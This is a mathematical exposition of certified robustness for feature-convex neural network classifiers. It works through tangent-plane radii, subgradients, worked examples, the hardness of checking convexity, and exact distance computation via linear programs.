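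### Zero gradients and kinks

The formula divides by the norm of the gradient, so a zero gradient would be a problem, as it was at the maximum of 1 − y² in the previous section. A convex function can have a zero gradient only at a minimum, because the tangent plane there is horizontal and the function never falls below it. If the score is positive at its minimum, it is positive everywhere, and the classifier assigns every input to the sensitive class. So the gradient at a sensitive-class input is never zero if the classifier predicts each class for some feature vectors.

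ReLU networks also have kinks between their linear regions, where the gradient does not exist. The proof needs only a subgradient of g at φ(x), which is any vector v with g(z) ≥ g(φ(x)) + v·(z − φ(x)) for all z. A convex function that is finite everywhere has at least one subgradient at every point. At a kink it has many, and each gives a sound radius.

*Dual Certified White-Box Inference for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Liu, Hu and Peng, 2026) notes that automatic differentiation, the standard software method for computing gradients, returns just one vector at a kink. In an ordinary network that vector can be wrong. For example, the function ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z and has slope 1, but software that sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 computes a slope of 0 at z = 0. In an input-convex network, non-negative weights prevent such cancellations, so the chain rule always produces a valid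 subgradient.

### A worked example

Take φ to be the identity, so that the features are the inputs themselves and the Lipschitz constant is 1 in every norm. Let the output function be

g(x) = (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − 4)

This is a small input-convex network with one hidden unit, whose output weight is 1, and passthrough connections that supply x₁ + x₂. At the input (3, 1), the linear part is 3 and the ReLU unit adds 2, so the score is 5. The gradient there is (3, 1), the sum of (1, 1) from the linear part and (2, 0) from the active ReLU unit.

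The tangent plane at this input is 5 + 3(y₁ − 3) + (y₂ − 1), or 3y₁ + y₂ − 5. It equals g where y₁ ≥ 2 and lies below g elsewhere. The radii are the score of 5 divided by each dual norm of (3, 1).

| Perturbation norm | Dual norm of (3, 1) | Tangent-plane radius | Nearest point where the plane is zero | Score at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | larger entry: 3 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 | (1.33, 1) | 1.33 |
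| l_2 | √(9 + 1) ≈ 3.16 | 5/3.16 ≈ 1.58 | (1.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| l_∞ | 3 + 1 = 4 | 5/4 = 1.25 | (1.75, −0.25) | 0.5 |

The score is still positive at all three points, so the true distances are larger than the certified radii.

The input (1, 2) shows the benefit of using a local gradient. The ReLU unit is inactive there, so the score is 2 and the gradient is (1, 1), which gives an l_1 radius of 2. The steepest gradient of g anywhere is (3, 1), so a certificate based on the global Lipschitz constant would give a radius of only 2/3. The l_1 ball of radius 2 extends into the steep region, as far as (3, 2), but the score at that point is 6.

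At the input (2, 1), the ReLU unit is at its kink. The score is 2, and every vector (1 + 2s, 1) with s between 0 and 1 is a subgradient. Setting s = 0 gives an l_1 radius of 2, and s = 1 gives 2/3. Both radii are sound, so a program with access to all the subgradients could use the one with the smallest dual norm. Liu and colleagues show how to recover the full set for one family of input-convex networks, although they use it to minimise the network's output.

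### Which decisions a convex score allows

When φ is the identity, the inputs that the classifier assigns to the other class form a convex set, because the set of points where a convex function is at most zero is convex. The classifier assigns all inputs outside that set to the sensitive class. Any non-empty closed convex set can be the region assigned to the other class, because the distance to such a set is a convex function that is zero on the set and positive outside it.

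Such a classifier can fit a finite set of training examples perfectly if no sensitive example is a weighted average of examples from the other class. Two mixed clouds of points in two dimensions rarely meet this condition, but it becomes easier to meet as the dimension grows. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that for M sensitive and N other examples drawn uniformly at random from a cube, the condition holds with probability 1 once the dimension is at least M + N.

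The CIFAR-10 training set contains 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, but each image has only 3,072 numbers, so this result does not apply to it. The theorem's bound for lower dimensions is practically zero with so many examples. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore tested the condition directly. For each cat, they searched for the weighted average of all the dogs that came closest to it, and they did the same for each dog with the cats. Every average was more than 52 away from its target in l_1 distance, so an input-convex network that classifies all these training images correctly must exist. But the one they trained without a feature map reached only 73.4% accuracy on the training images, and they list finding a perfect one as an open problem.

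The restriction matters when the other class surrounds the sensitive one. Suppose that one class clusters around the origin and the other forms a ring around it. A convex set can contain the cluster and exclude the ring, which is what is needed if the ring is the sensitive class. If the cluster is sensitive, the convex set would have to contain the whole ring but not its centre, which is impossible.

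### The feature map and its constants

A feature map that outputs both x and |x|, the list of absolute values, solves the ring problem. In two dimensions, let u = x and v = |x|, and take g(u, v) = 1 − v₁ − v₂, which is convex because it is linear in the features. As a function of the input, the score is 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which is positive inside a diamond around the origin and is not convex. The theorem still applies because it requires convexity only in the features.

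For their CIFAR-10 experiments, Pfrommer and colleagues used a centred version:

φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|)

Here μ is the average brightness of each colour channel over the data set, so it is three numbers repeated across the image. The map doubles the number of features, to q = 2d.

To find its Lipschitz constants, consider a perturbation δ. The first half of the features changes by exactly δ. Let e be the change in the second half. The absolute value of a number can't change by more than the number itself, so |e_i| ≤ |δ_i| in every coordinate. The total change in the features is then at most:

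- in l_1, ‖δ‖₁ + ‖e‖₁ ≤ 2‖δ‖₁, so the constant is 2;
- in l_2, √(‖δ‖₂² + ‖e‖₂²) ≤ √2 ‖δ‖₂, so the constant is √2;
- in l_∞, the larger of ‖δ‖_∞ and ‖e‖_∞, which is at most ‖δ‖_∞, so the constant is 1.

For general p the constant is 2^(1/p). None of these constants can be smaller, because |e_i| equals |δ_i| whenever no coordinate crosses its mean.

In the diamond example, where μ = 0, the input (0.2, 0.1) has a score of 0.7. The gradient in feature space is (0, 0, −1, −1), whose dual norms for l_1, l_2 and l_∞ are 1, √2 and 2. Multiplying these by the constants 2, √2 and 1, respectively, gives 2 each time, so the certified radius is 0.7/2 = 0.35 in all three norms.

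A more elaborate feature map could make the classifier more accurate, but its Lipschitz constant appears in the denominator of the certified radius and would also have to be proved. Pfrommer and colleagues found that the identity was enough for telling handwritten threes from eights and for recognising malware.

### Computing the radius

The procedure has three steps.

1. Compute the features φ(x) and run the network g forward to get the score. If the score plus τ is not positive, the input gets no certificate.
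2. Run one backward pass from the score to the features, which gives the gradient v = ∇g(φ(x)).
3. For each norm of interest, compute the dual norm of v, multiply it by Lip_p(φ), and divide the score plus τ by the result.

Step 3 goes through only q numbers, so the forward and backward passes take up almost all the computation. The gradient doesn't depend on the norm or the threshold, so the same two passes give the radius for every τ and every p for which Lip_p(φ) is known. In the worked example, setting τ = −1 reduces the numerator from 5 to 4 and the l_1 radius from 1.67 to 1.33, without running the network again. Pfrommer and colleagues can therefore plot certified accuracy over a range of radii and thresholds, which they describe as computationally prohibitive for conventional certification methods.

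The backward pass must stop at the features, because the gradient of the whole score with respect to the input can give an unsound radius. For example, with a single input number, φ(x) = (x, |x|) and g(u, v) = 1 − u − v, the score is 1 for all negative x and 1 − 2x for positive x. At x = −1, the gradient with respect to the input is zero, so the formula would give an infinite radius, although the decision changes at x = 0.5. The gradient of g with respect to the features is (−1, −1), which gives the sound radius 0.5 in every norm.

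### Why the other class gets no such certificate

Certifying an input in the other class means showing that the score stays at or below zero throughout a ball. This requires an upper bound on g, but a tangent plane bounds a convex function only from below.

Using the formula anyway can give false certificates. In the worked example, the input (1.9, −2) has a score of −1.1 and a gradient of (1, 1), so the formula gives an l_1 radius of 1.1. But increasing x₁ activates the ReLU unit at 2, after which the score rises three times as fast and reaches zero at x₁ = 2.33, only 0.43 from the input.

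Convexity also provides upper bounds, but computing them takes more work. A convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses this fact to construct networks that are known to be robust, for testing verification software. An l_∞ ball in d dimensions is a box with 2^d corners, far too many to check for an image. The same is true of the maximum over an l_1 ball, which has only 2d corners. When φ is the identity, 1,568 evaluations are enough to decide exactly whether a 784-pixel image in the other class is safe at a given l_1 radius. An l_2 ball has no corners, and the maximum may be anywhere on its surface. Certifying an input in the sensitive class takes a single gradient for any of these norms.

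The sensitive class must be chosen before training, since the choice determines which class gets the positive scores. Negating the score of a finished network does not give the other class a certificate, because the negated score is concave and its one-sided bound still covers only the original sensitive class. The exception is a linear g, which is both convex and concave and equals its own tangent plane, so both classes get certificates.

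### More than two classes

Pfrommer and colleagues suggest two extensions to multi-class problems in which one class is sensitive. The simpler extension first uses a feature-convex classifier, whose decision has a certificate, to separate the sensitive class from the others. A second classifier of any kind then sorts the remaining inputs into their classes, without a certificate.

They tried a version of this on Malimg, a collection of malware files stored as images with one pixel per byte. The feature-convex classifier decides whether a file is clean or malware, with malware as the sensitive class, and an ordinary ResNet-18 network then names one of 24 malware families. Licensing restrictions generally prevent researchers from sharing clean programs, so files from one large malware family stood in for them. The combined system classified 96.5% of the files correctly. Its certificates guarantee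 that a small change cannot make a detected malware file pass as clean, but not that the named family stays the same.

The other extension gives every class its own score. The score g₁ of the sensitive class is convex, and the scores of all the other classes are concave, which a designer can arrange by negating the output of a convex network. Subtracting a concave function from a convex one gives a convex function, so the theorem applies to each gap g₁ − g_i. The certified radius is the smallest of the results:

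r(x) = min over i of [g₁(φ(x)) − g_i(φ(x))] / ( Lip_p(φ) · ‖∇g₁(φ(x)) − ∇g_i(φ(x))‖_q )

Making all the scores convex would not give every class a certificate, because the difference of two convex functions need not be convex. For example, the gap 1 − y² is the difference between the convex functions 1 + y² and 2y², and using its gradient at zero would again wrongly give an infinite radius. In fact, every function with bounded curvature is a difference of two convex functions, since adding a large enough multiple of ‖y‖₂² makes it convex, and that multiple is itself convex. Two convex scores therefore allow the narrow bumps of the previous section, so knowing only that each score is convex gives no certificate.

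### What the claim of independence means

Pfrommer and colleagues emphasise that their certificates are "independent of the architecture of f", where f is the whole classifier. Anderson, one of the paper's two lead authors, repeats the sentence unchanged in the dissertation *Provably Robust Machine Learning through Structure-Aware Computation* (2024).

The theorem holds for every classifier with a Lipschitz feature map and a convex output function. Its proof doesn't use the network with non-negative weights, which is defined separately. The formula stays the same if a designer adds layers, replaces matrices with convolutions or chooses a convex function that is not a neural network. If two such classifiers have the same score and gradient at φ(x) and the same Lipschitz constant, they get the same radius, even if their layers differ. Pfrommer and colleagues contrast this with networks built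 from specialised layers, which directly certify only one norm.

The claim applies only to feature-convex classifiers. Just before making it, Pfrommer and colleagues write that the certificates need no change to "the feature-convex network's training procedure or architecture", which assumes that the network is already feature-convex. An ordinary image network usually is not, so its owner would have to train a new one. Computing the certificate requires only the value and gradient of g at φ(x) and the constant Lip_p(φ), not the weights. But the certificate is valid only if g is convex, which Pfrommer and colleagues ensure by constraining the signs of the weights.

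## Whether convexity counts as an assumption about architecture

The tangent-plane radius has two premises, a convex output function g and a known Lipschitz constant for the feature map φ, and neither is about layers. But Pfrommer and colleagues make g convex by forbidding negative weights in most of the network, which looks very much like a rule about architecture. One can reply that convexity is a property of the function a network computes, and that the theorem holds however g is made convex.

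### Convex networks with negative weights

Some networks break the sign constraint and are convex anyway. Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025), in *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks*, give this example with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(−a + b − 1) + ReLU(2a + b − 0.5), where a = ReLU(x₁) and b = ReLU(x₂)

The weight of −1 on a violates the constraint. To see why f is still convex, fix x₂ = 2 and increase x₁:

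| Range of x₁ | Slope of the first term | Slope of the second term | Slope of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| above 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The first term bends downward at x₁ = 0, but the second bends upward there by twice as much. Along this line, the first term is active only where b exceeds 1, and the second is active wherever b exceeds 0.5, so the upward bend outweighs the downward one wherever the first term is active.

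The tangent-plane certificate therefore applies to f. At the input (0.5, 2), the score is 3 and the gradient is (1, 2), so with a decision threshold of 1 the l_1 radius is (3 − 1)/2 = 1.

Gagneux and colleagues prove that no network of the same depth and width can compute f while satisfying the sign constraint, even with passthrough connections. With a single hidden layer, however, a network with non-negative output weights can compute every convex function that an unconstrained network of the same width can.

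They also drew 10,000 random networks for each of several small sizes and counted the convex ones. For the size in the example, a random network satisfies the sign constraint with probability 1/64, or about 1.6%, and roughly four times as many networks were convex as would satisfy it. With one more unit, that ratio more than doubled. The sign constraint therefore covers only some of the convex networks, although most random networks are not convex.

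This supports the reply, but without the sign constraint, automatic differentiation can return an invalid gradient at a kink, and the radius computed from it may be too large. A program that certifies other kinds of convex networks has to handle kinks separately.

### Which existing networks qualify

Read literally, the definition of a feature-convex classifier includes almost every two-class network. If φ is the network's whole score and g(u) = u, then g is linear and therefore convex, and the tangent-plane radius is the score divided by its Lipschitz constant, which is the ordinary Lipschitz certificate. Alternatively, φ can be all the layers except a linear last one, as in the split Yang and colleagues used.

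In both cases someone has to prove a Lipschitz constant for a deep network, usually from its weights. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that off-the-shelf models tend to have large constants, which make such guarantees loose. Moving layers from g into φ means that less of the network has to be convex, but more of it needs a proven constant. The certificate takes little computation when φ is a simple map with a known constant and g, which performs most of the network's computation, is convex. An ordinary pretrained network usually doesn't meet this stricter version of the definition.

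The owner of such a network could set the offending negative weights to zero instead of training a new one, since Gagneux and colleagues note that this is enough to make a ReLU network convex. But the altered network would compute a different function, possibly a much less accurate one, and the certificate would cover only its decisions.

### Checking convexity after training

If convexity is a property of the function, perhaps one could test a finished network for it. A convex function's value at the midpoint of two inputs is never above the average of its values at those inputs, so a single violation is enough to refute convexity. The function ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), which is the first term of the example at x₂ = 2, equals 1 at x = −1, 1 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1. The midpoint value of 1 exceeds the average of 0.5, so the function is not convex.

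A program with access only to outputs and gradients can't establish that a function is convex, however many such tests the function passes. Subtracting a sufficiently narrow bump from a convex function can make it nonconvex while leaving all the tested values and gradients unchanged, as in the argument against certificates based on samples alone.

Knowing the weights allows an exact test of convexity. A ReLU network is linear within each region, so it is convex if its slope never decreases from one region to the next. Gagneux and colleagues show that checking one pair of points per shared boundary is enough. They also express the condition in terms of the weights, using a sum defined for each hidden unit at any input where it alone switches on or off. This sum adds the products of the weights along every path from that unit to the output on which all later units are active. The network is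 convex if and only if the sum is never negative for any unit, provided that every unit switches alone somewhere and every change of slope comes from a single unit. In the example, the two paths from unit a have products −1 and 2. The sum is 1 when both are active, 2 when only the second is, and 0 when neither is.

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but a modified forward pass computes each sum without listing the paths. The number of regions is a more serious obstacle. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit of order n^(hd) on the number of regions for a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n units. The exponent is 4 for two inputs and two hidden layers, and 1,568 for a network with the same depth that takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Gagneux and colleagues'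 experiments used two inputs and at most seven units per layer.

An efficient general method for deciding whether a network is convex is unlikely to exist. Froese and colleagues show that the problem takes polynomial time with one hidden layer, because one can group the units that switch along the same hyperplane and check each group's total bend. With two or more hidden layers, the problem is coNP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm would imply P = NP.

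Their proof starts from a standard hard problem, which is to decide whether a graph whose vertices have k colours contains k vertices, one of each colour, that are all joined to one another. It encodes the graph in the weights of a network with k inputs, each of which selects a vertex of one colour. Narrow spikes in the first hidden layer add to a score for valid vertices and existing edges, and a final ReLU unit outputs zero unless the score reaches a level that only a complete solution can reach. If the graph has no solution, the network outputs zero everywhere, which is convex. If it has one, the output rises above zero somewhere but never exceeds 1, which is impossible for a convex function on the whole space. A fast test for convexity would therefore give a fast way to solve the graph problem.

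The result concerns the worst case, and a designer can avoid the problem by building the network to obey the sign constraint. Anyone with access to the weights can confirm this by checking each one once, and the layer-by-layer argument then proves convexity. The formula is therefore independent of the architecture, but in practice the proof that it applies comes from the weights, so someone who can only query the network has to trust its designer that it is convex.

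The certificate also does not require global convexity. If φ is the identity and all valid images have pixels between 0 and 1, the tangent-plane bound needs to hold only for inputs in that range. The test of Gagneux and colleagues works on any convex region, and a smaller region may contain fewer boundaries to check. The resulting radius covers only perturbations that keep the input inside the region.

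### What convex classifiers can represent

The premise also limits which classifiers a designer can use. When φ is the identity, the inputs assigned to the non-sensitive class must form a convex set. Pfrommer and colleagues call two sets of examples convexly separable if some convex set contains all the non-sensitive examples and none of the sensitive ones.

They prove that the sign constraint adds no further restriction if the network can be as large as necessary. An input-convex ReLU network can match any classifier with a convex score on any bounded convex region, except on a subset of arbitrarily small volume. An input-convex ReLU network can also correctly classify every example in any finite, convexly separable data set. Neither theorem bounds the network's size. Gagneux and colleagues observe that a standard construction for exact representation uses one unit per layer and as many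 layers as the function has linear pieces, which is far from anything people would train.

The theorem of Pfrommer and colleagues about random data guarantees convex separability once the dimension reaches the total number of examples. In fewer dimensions d, with M sensitive and N other examples, the probability of separability is at least

1 − (1 − M! N! / (M + N)!)^d

The fraction M! N! / (M + N)! is the chance that, in one given coordinate, all the sensitive examples lie on a specified side of all the others. The formula gives the chance that at least one coordinate separates the classes in this very crude way. With ten examples in each class, the fraction is 1/184,756, and the lower bound jumps from about 0.01% in 19 dimensions to 100% in 20. The jump occurs because a different argument applies from M + N dimensions up, so the formula is a poor guide to how likely separation is in fewer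 dimensions.

For the CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, the direct check guarantees that a perfect classifier exists for the training images, but not for new ones. The smallest convex set containing all the training dogs is the set of their weighted averages. A classifier that labeled only this set as dogs would fit the training data perfectly, but a new photograph of a dog is very unlikely to be an exact weighted average of old ones, so the classifier would probably label it a cat. A useful convex set has to extend well beyond the training dogs while excluding most cats, and no theorem here shows that one exists.

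In practice the networks underfit, and the one without a feature map fell far short of fitting even its training images. Pfrommer and colleagues cite earlier findings that input-convex networks tend not to overfit, and they see room for better design and optimisation. The results of Gagneux and colleagues suggest that the sign constraint may be one reason for the underfitting. At a fixed size, it excludes some convex functions that an unconstrained network could compute, so a network may fail to fit the data even though a convex function could.

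With the feature map (x − μ, |x − μ|), the convex classifier correctly classified 68.0% of the cat and dog test images. The accuracy of the six other certified classifiers in the comparison ranged from 61.6% to 76.1%. Their designs all involve compromises too, so these figures do not isolate how much convexity reduces accuracy, but they show that the convex classifier was not unusually inaccurate for a certified one.

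### Allowing some downward curvature

Convexity is one end of a range of premises. Suppose that g may curve downward, but that its second derivative in any direction is never below −K. For l_2 perturbations of the features, the tangent plane then needs a correction. At distance r from the input, the score is at least

g − Gr − Kr²/2

where g is the score at the input and G is the l_2 norm of its gradient there. This stays positive up to

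r = (−G + √(G² + 2Kg)) / K

which has the same form as the second-order certificate of Weng and colleagues. Their constant limited curvature in both directions, but upward curvature can't endanger a positive score, so K needs to limit only the downward kind. Multiplying the top and bottom by G + √(G² + 2Kg) gives the equivalent form 2g / (G + √(G² + 2Kg)), which at K = 0 is the tangent-plane radius g/G. With a feature map, the result must still be divided by its l_2 Lipschitz constant.

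For a score of 5 and a gradient of (3, 1), as in the worked example of the previous section, G is √10 and the radius shrinks as follows:

| Allowed downward curvature K | Certified l_2 radius |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 1.54 |
| 1 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.29 |

A small departure from convexity reduces the radius only slightly. When K is large, the radius is roughly √(2g/K), so a hundredfold increase in K shrinks it about tenfold. This relaxation does not help with ordinary ReLU networks, because at a downward kink the slope drops suddenly, which no finite K can bound.

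Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, developed a certificate of this type for networks with smooth activations. They look for the boundary point nearest to the input x₀ by minimising

½‖x − x₀‖₂² + ηf(x)

over x, where f is the score gap and η is a non-negative number. The first term has an upward curvature of 1 in every direction, while the second curves downward by at most ηK. For η up to 1/K, the sum is therefore convex, and a standard solver can find its minimum. Each such minimum is a lower bound on half the squared distance to the boundary, so they use the η that gives the largest one. If the minimising x then lies on the boundary, the bound equals the true distance. This happened in about 44% of cases for a two-layer MNIST network, 23% for three layers and 20% for four.

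K is calculated from the network's layers. With one hidden layer, the matrix of second derivatives is WᵀD(x)W, where W holds the hidden layer's weights. The input affects only the diagonal matrix D(x), through the second derivatives of the activations. Singla and Feizi replace each diagonal entry with its lowest possible value, and the smallest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix gives −K. Deeper networks need a sum with one term for each hidden layer. Without special training, the bound can be so large that the certificate becomes useless, particularly for deep networks, so Singla and Feizi add the bound to the training loss as a penalty.

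But the theorem behind the certificate is stated without reference to layers, and Singla and Feizi note that it holds for any function with continuous gradients once the curvature bounds are known. By the standard that Pfrommer and colleagues apply to their own result, this certificate is also independent of the architecture. In practice, the sign constraint guarantees K = 0 without any calculation, whereas a general smooth network requires computing K from the weights and accepting a loose value.

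### Minima of convex functions

Another way to relax convexity does work for ReLU networks. Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2023), in *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that every ReLU network with a single output can be written as

f(x) = min over i of max over j of (a_ij·x + b_ij)

Each inner maximum g_i is a convex function. The score f is positive at a point exactly when every g_i is, so a ball is safe for f if it is safe for every g_i. We can therefore get a sound radius for f by applying the tangent-plane certificate to each g_i and taking the smallest radius.

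For example, the diamond-shaped score 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| is the minimum of the four linear functions 1 ± x₁ ± x₂. At (0.2, 0.1) the smallest of them is 0.7. Every gradient has entries of ±1, so its dual norms for l_1, l_2 and l_∞ are 1, √2 and 2. Dividing 0.7 by these gives radii of 0.7, 0.49 and 0.35, which are the true distances (up to rounding) because each piece is linear. The feature map (x, |x|) gave 0.35 in all three norms.

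When the pieces are not linear, the tangent planes may be loose, so Anderson and colleagues minimise f over the whole ball. They write this as a single convex optimisation problem over probability distributions on the ball, with one weighted point for each g_i. Under mild conditions the minimum is exact, and the solution also gives the worst perturbation.

They tested the method on MNIST threes and eights under l_∞ perturbations, using a min-max classifier with 15 inner maxima of 15 linear functions each. Checking one image at one radius took 0.48 seconds on average. α,β-CROWN, a leading verification program that works through a network's layers, took 3.67 seconds on a ReLU network with 100 hidden units. The min-max classifier also had larger certified radii, but the two classifiers differed in form and training, so the gap does not reflect the certificates alone.

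Anderson and colleagues trained their classifier in min-max form from the start. Their theorem guarantees that an existing ReLU network also has such a form, but the form may need an enormous number of pieces, and they leave efficient conversion to future work. No conversion can be efficient for every network unless P = NP. Such a conversion would allow exact verification in polynomial time, and Froese and colleagues list exact verification among the problems known to be hard.

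## How far the tangent-plane radius falls short of the true distance

The tangent-plane radius can fall short of the true distance for three reasons. The certificate replaces g with its tangent plane, although g may bend upward away from it. It assumes the features move in whichever direction makes the plane fall fastest, although there may be no input with the resulting features. It also assumes φ stretches every perturbation by its full Lipschitz constant. The certified radius equals the true distance if, for some perturbation that brings the score to zero, g still equals its tangent plane and both assumptions hold.

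If φ is the identity, it preserves the length of every perturbation, and an attacker can move the features in any direction. The tangent-plane radius can then fall short of the true distance only because g bends upward.

### The loss from the upward bend

The running example has the score g(x) = (x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − 4). At the input (3, 1), the score is 5 and its gradient is (3, 1). The ReLU adds the larger of 0 and 2x₁ − 4, so g is the larger of two linear functions, x₁ + x₂ − 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ − 5.

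Any point with a score of zero or less must therefore satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. At (3, 1) the sum is 4, which exceeds this limit by 3, so the linear distance formula puts every point with a score of zero or less at least 3 away in l_1, 3/√2 in l_2 and 3/2 in l_∞. The boundary points in the table lie at exactly these distances, so these are the true distances.

| Perturbation norm | Tangent-plane radius | True distance | Radius as a share of the distance | A nearest boundary point |
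|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_1 | 1.67 | 3 | 56% | (0, 1) |
| l_2 | 1.58 | 2.12 | 75% | (1.5, −0.5) |
| l_∞ | 1.25 | 1.5 | 83% | (1.5, −0.5) |

The shortfall depends on the norm because the gradient changes direction on the way to the boundary. The gradient is (3, 1) where x₁ is above 2 and (1, 1) where x₁ is below 2, but the tangent plane has slope (3, 1) everywhere. Where x₁ is below 2, the plane is therefore steeper than the score. Under l_1, only the largest entry of the gradient counts, so the plane is three times as steep (3 against 1). Under l_2 it is 2.24 times as steep (√10 against √2), and under l_∞ it is twice as steep (4 against 2).

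The l_1 radius is not always the loosest. The score (3x₁ + x₂ − 4) + ReLU(x₂) has a kink at x₂ = 0. At (3, 1) the score is 7 and its gradient is (3, 2). The l_1 radius of 7/3 is exact, because the smallest l_1 attack changes only x₁ and never crosses the kink. The smallest l_∞ attack changes both coordinates and crosses the kink, so the l_∞ radius is 1.4 while the true distance is 1.5.

With the identity as feature map, checking whether the radius is exact takes one more evaluation. Find a point where the tangent plane reaches zero at distance r(x) from the input, and compute the score there. If it is zero, the radius is exact. In a ReLU network this happens whenever the straight path to that point stays within one linear region, as it does in all three norms for the input (1, 2) in the running example. (Under l_1 and l_∞ the plane can have several nearest zeros, and one with a score of zero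 is enough.)

For the l_2 norm, *On subgradient projectors* (2014) shows that if the plane's nearest zero lies at distance e from the set of inputs with score at most zero, the true distance is at least √(r² + e²), where r is the tangent-plane radius. By the triangle inequality, the true distance is also at most r + e. At (3, 1), the plane's nearest zero is (1.5, 0.5) and e = 0.71, so the true distance is between 1.73 and 2.29.

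### How bad the loss can get

Convexity also limits the loss from the other side. Let z be the boundary point nearest to the input x, at distance D, and let s be the gradient at z. (At a kink, s is a suitably chosen subgradient.) The tangent plane at z rises towards x as fast as its slope allows, so convexity gives g(x) ≥ ‖s‖_q D. Dividing by the dual norm of the gradient at x yields

r(x) / D ≥ ‖s‖_q / ‖∇g(x)‖_q

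The certified radius is therefore at least a third of the true distance if the score is at most three times as steep at the input as at the boundary. The derivation assumes that g is negative somewhere, which is true for any ordinary choice of threshold.

For convex scores in general, though, the tangent-plane radius can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the true distance. The one-dimensional scores y² − 1, y⁴ − 1 and y⁸ − 1 give the same decisions because each is positive exactly when |y| exceeds 1. At y = 3 the true distance is 2 for all of them, but the tangent-plane radii are 1.33, 0.74 and 0.37. Higher even powers bring the radius as close to zero as one likes. The score |y| − 1 gives the same decisions, and its radius is exactly 2.

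The last case generalises to every classifier with a convex score, because the l_2 distance to the set of non-sensitive inputs is also a convex score and makes the same decisions. This distance changes at rate 1 along the shortest path to the set and no faster in any other direction, so its gradient has norm 1 and its tangent-plane radius equals the true l_2 distance at every input. The same holds for any other l_p norm, with distance measured in that norm. A small radius may therefore reflect only how the network represents its boundary, as with Lipschitz certificates. It does not follow that training can find a network close to the distance score.

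### The loss from the feature map

A feature map with absolute values can make the radius fall short of the true distance even when g is linear and the tangent plane introduces no error. For example, suppose the input x is a single number, so a perturbation has the same size in every l_p norm, and let φ(x) = (x, |x|). The Lipschitz constant of φ is 2 for l_1, √2 for l_2 and 1 for l_∞. If we write the features as (u, v) and set g(u, v) = v − 1, the score is |x| − 1.

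At x = 3 the score is 2 and the nearest boundary point is 1, at a distance of 2. The gradient of g is (0, 1), which has length 1 in every norm. The certified radii are therefore 2/2 = 1, 2/√2 = 1.41 and 2/1 = 2.

Under l_1 and l_2, the tangent-plane radius falls short because no input can reach the nearest feature vector with a score of zero. The input 3 has the features (3, 3), and the nearest such vector is (3, 1), which is 2 away. No input has those features, because the absolute value of 3 is not 1. An attacker has to go to (1, 1), which is 4 away in l_1 and 2.83 in l_2. Under l_∞, (1, 1) is 2 away, as close as (3, 1), so the radius equals the true distance.

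A different score produces the same three radii for a different reason. With g(u, v) = u + 1, the score is x + 1, and x = 1 is again 2 units from the boundary. The nearest feature vector with a score of zero is now (−1, 1), which is reachable because it is the feature vector of the input −1. The Lipschitz constant for l_1 allows the features to move 4 units when the input moves 2, but the feature vectors at 1 and −1 are only 2 units apart because |x| is the same at both inputs. The loss comes entirely from using one constant for the whole feature map.

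The l_∞ radius can also be smaller than the true distance. With g(u, v) = 1 − u − v, the earlier example of an unsafe input gradient, the certified radius at x = −1 is 0.5 in every norm, but the boundary is at x = 0.5, which is 1.5 away.

A short derivation recovers some of this radius at no extra cost. For the map (x − μ, |x − μ|), let a_i and b_i be the entries of the gradient of g for the two features that come from coordinate i. A perturbation δ_i changes each of these features by at most |δ_i|, so together they lower the tangent plane by at most (|a_i| + |b_i|)|δ_i|. Adding this up over the coordinates and applying Hölder's inequality gives the certified radius

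g(φ(x)) / ‖c‖_q, where c_i = |a_i| + |b_i|

The formula needs the same forward and backward pass as before. Its radius is never smaller than the theorem's, and it can be up to twice as large under l_1 and √2 times as large under l_2. Under l_∞ the two are equal. In both examples with a true distance of 2, the formula gives 2 in every norm. For the diamond-shaped score 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| at (0.2, 0.1), the theorem gives 0.35 in every norm, while the formula gives the true distances, which are 0.7 under l_1, 0.49 under l_2 and 0.35 under l_∞. The formula gives no improvement for 1 − u − v at −1, where both entries are −1 and the radius stays at 0.5.

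### Exact distances from the layers

When φ is the identity, two methods close the entire gap that the upward bend creates between the tangent-plane radius and the true distance. One uses the weights, and the other uses only values and gradients. Both follow from standard results in convex optimisation.

Let C be the set of inputs with a score of zero or less, which is convex because g is. For an input x in the sensitive class, the true distance is the distance to C, which is the minimum of ‖y − x‖ over all y with g(y) ≤ 0. *Geometric problems*, a chapter of Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook *Convex Optimization*, shows that finding this minimum is a convex optimisation problem in any norm. Any local minimum of such a problem is also a global minimum.

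For an input-convex ReLU network under l_1 or l_∞, the problem becomes a linear program, which means minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. The trick is to treat the hidden values h₁, …, h_{L−1} as extra variables and to replace each ReLU equation with two inequalities:

minimise ‖y − x‖_p

subject to h_l ≥ A_l h_{l−1} + C_l y + b_l and h_l ≥ 0 for l = 1, …, L − 1, with h₀ = y,

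and A_L h_{L−1} + C_L y + b_L ≤ 0

These inequalities allow the hidden values to be larger than the ones the network computes. But the weights on hidden values are non-negative, so a larger hidden value cannot lower the final score. If the larger values satisfy the last constraint, the network's own values do too. The program's feasible points y are therefore exactly those in C, and its minimum is the true distance.

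Amos and colleagues introduced this reformulation to minimise a network's output, and *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* uses it for the same purpose. The paper notes that ordinary ReLU networks need binary variables, which record whether each unit is on or off and can make the problem exponentially harder. Dropping those variables would make the answer sound but useless for an ordinary network in which a hidden value has a negative weight in the score. The program could increase that value without limit, push the score below zero at any y, and report a distance of 0.

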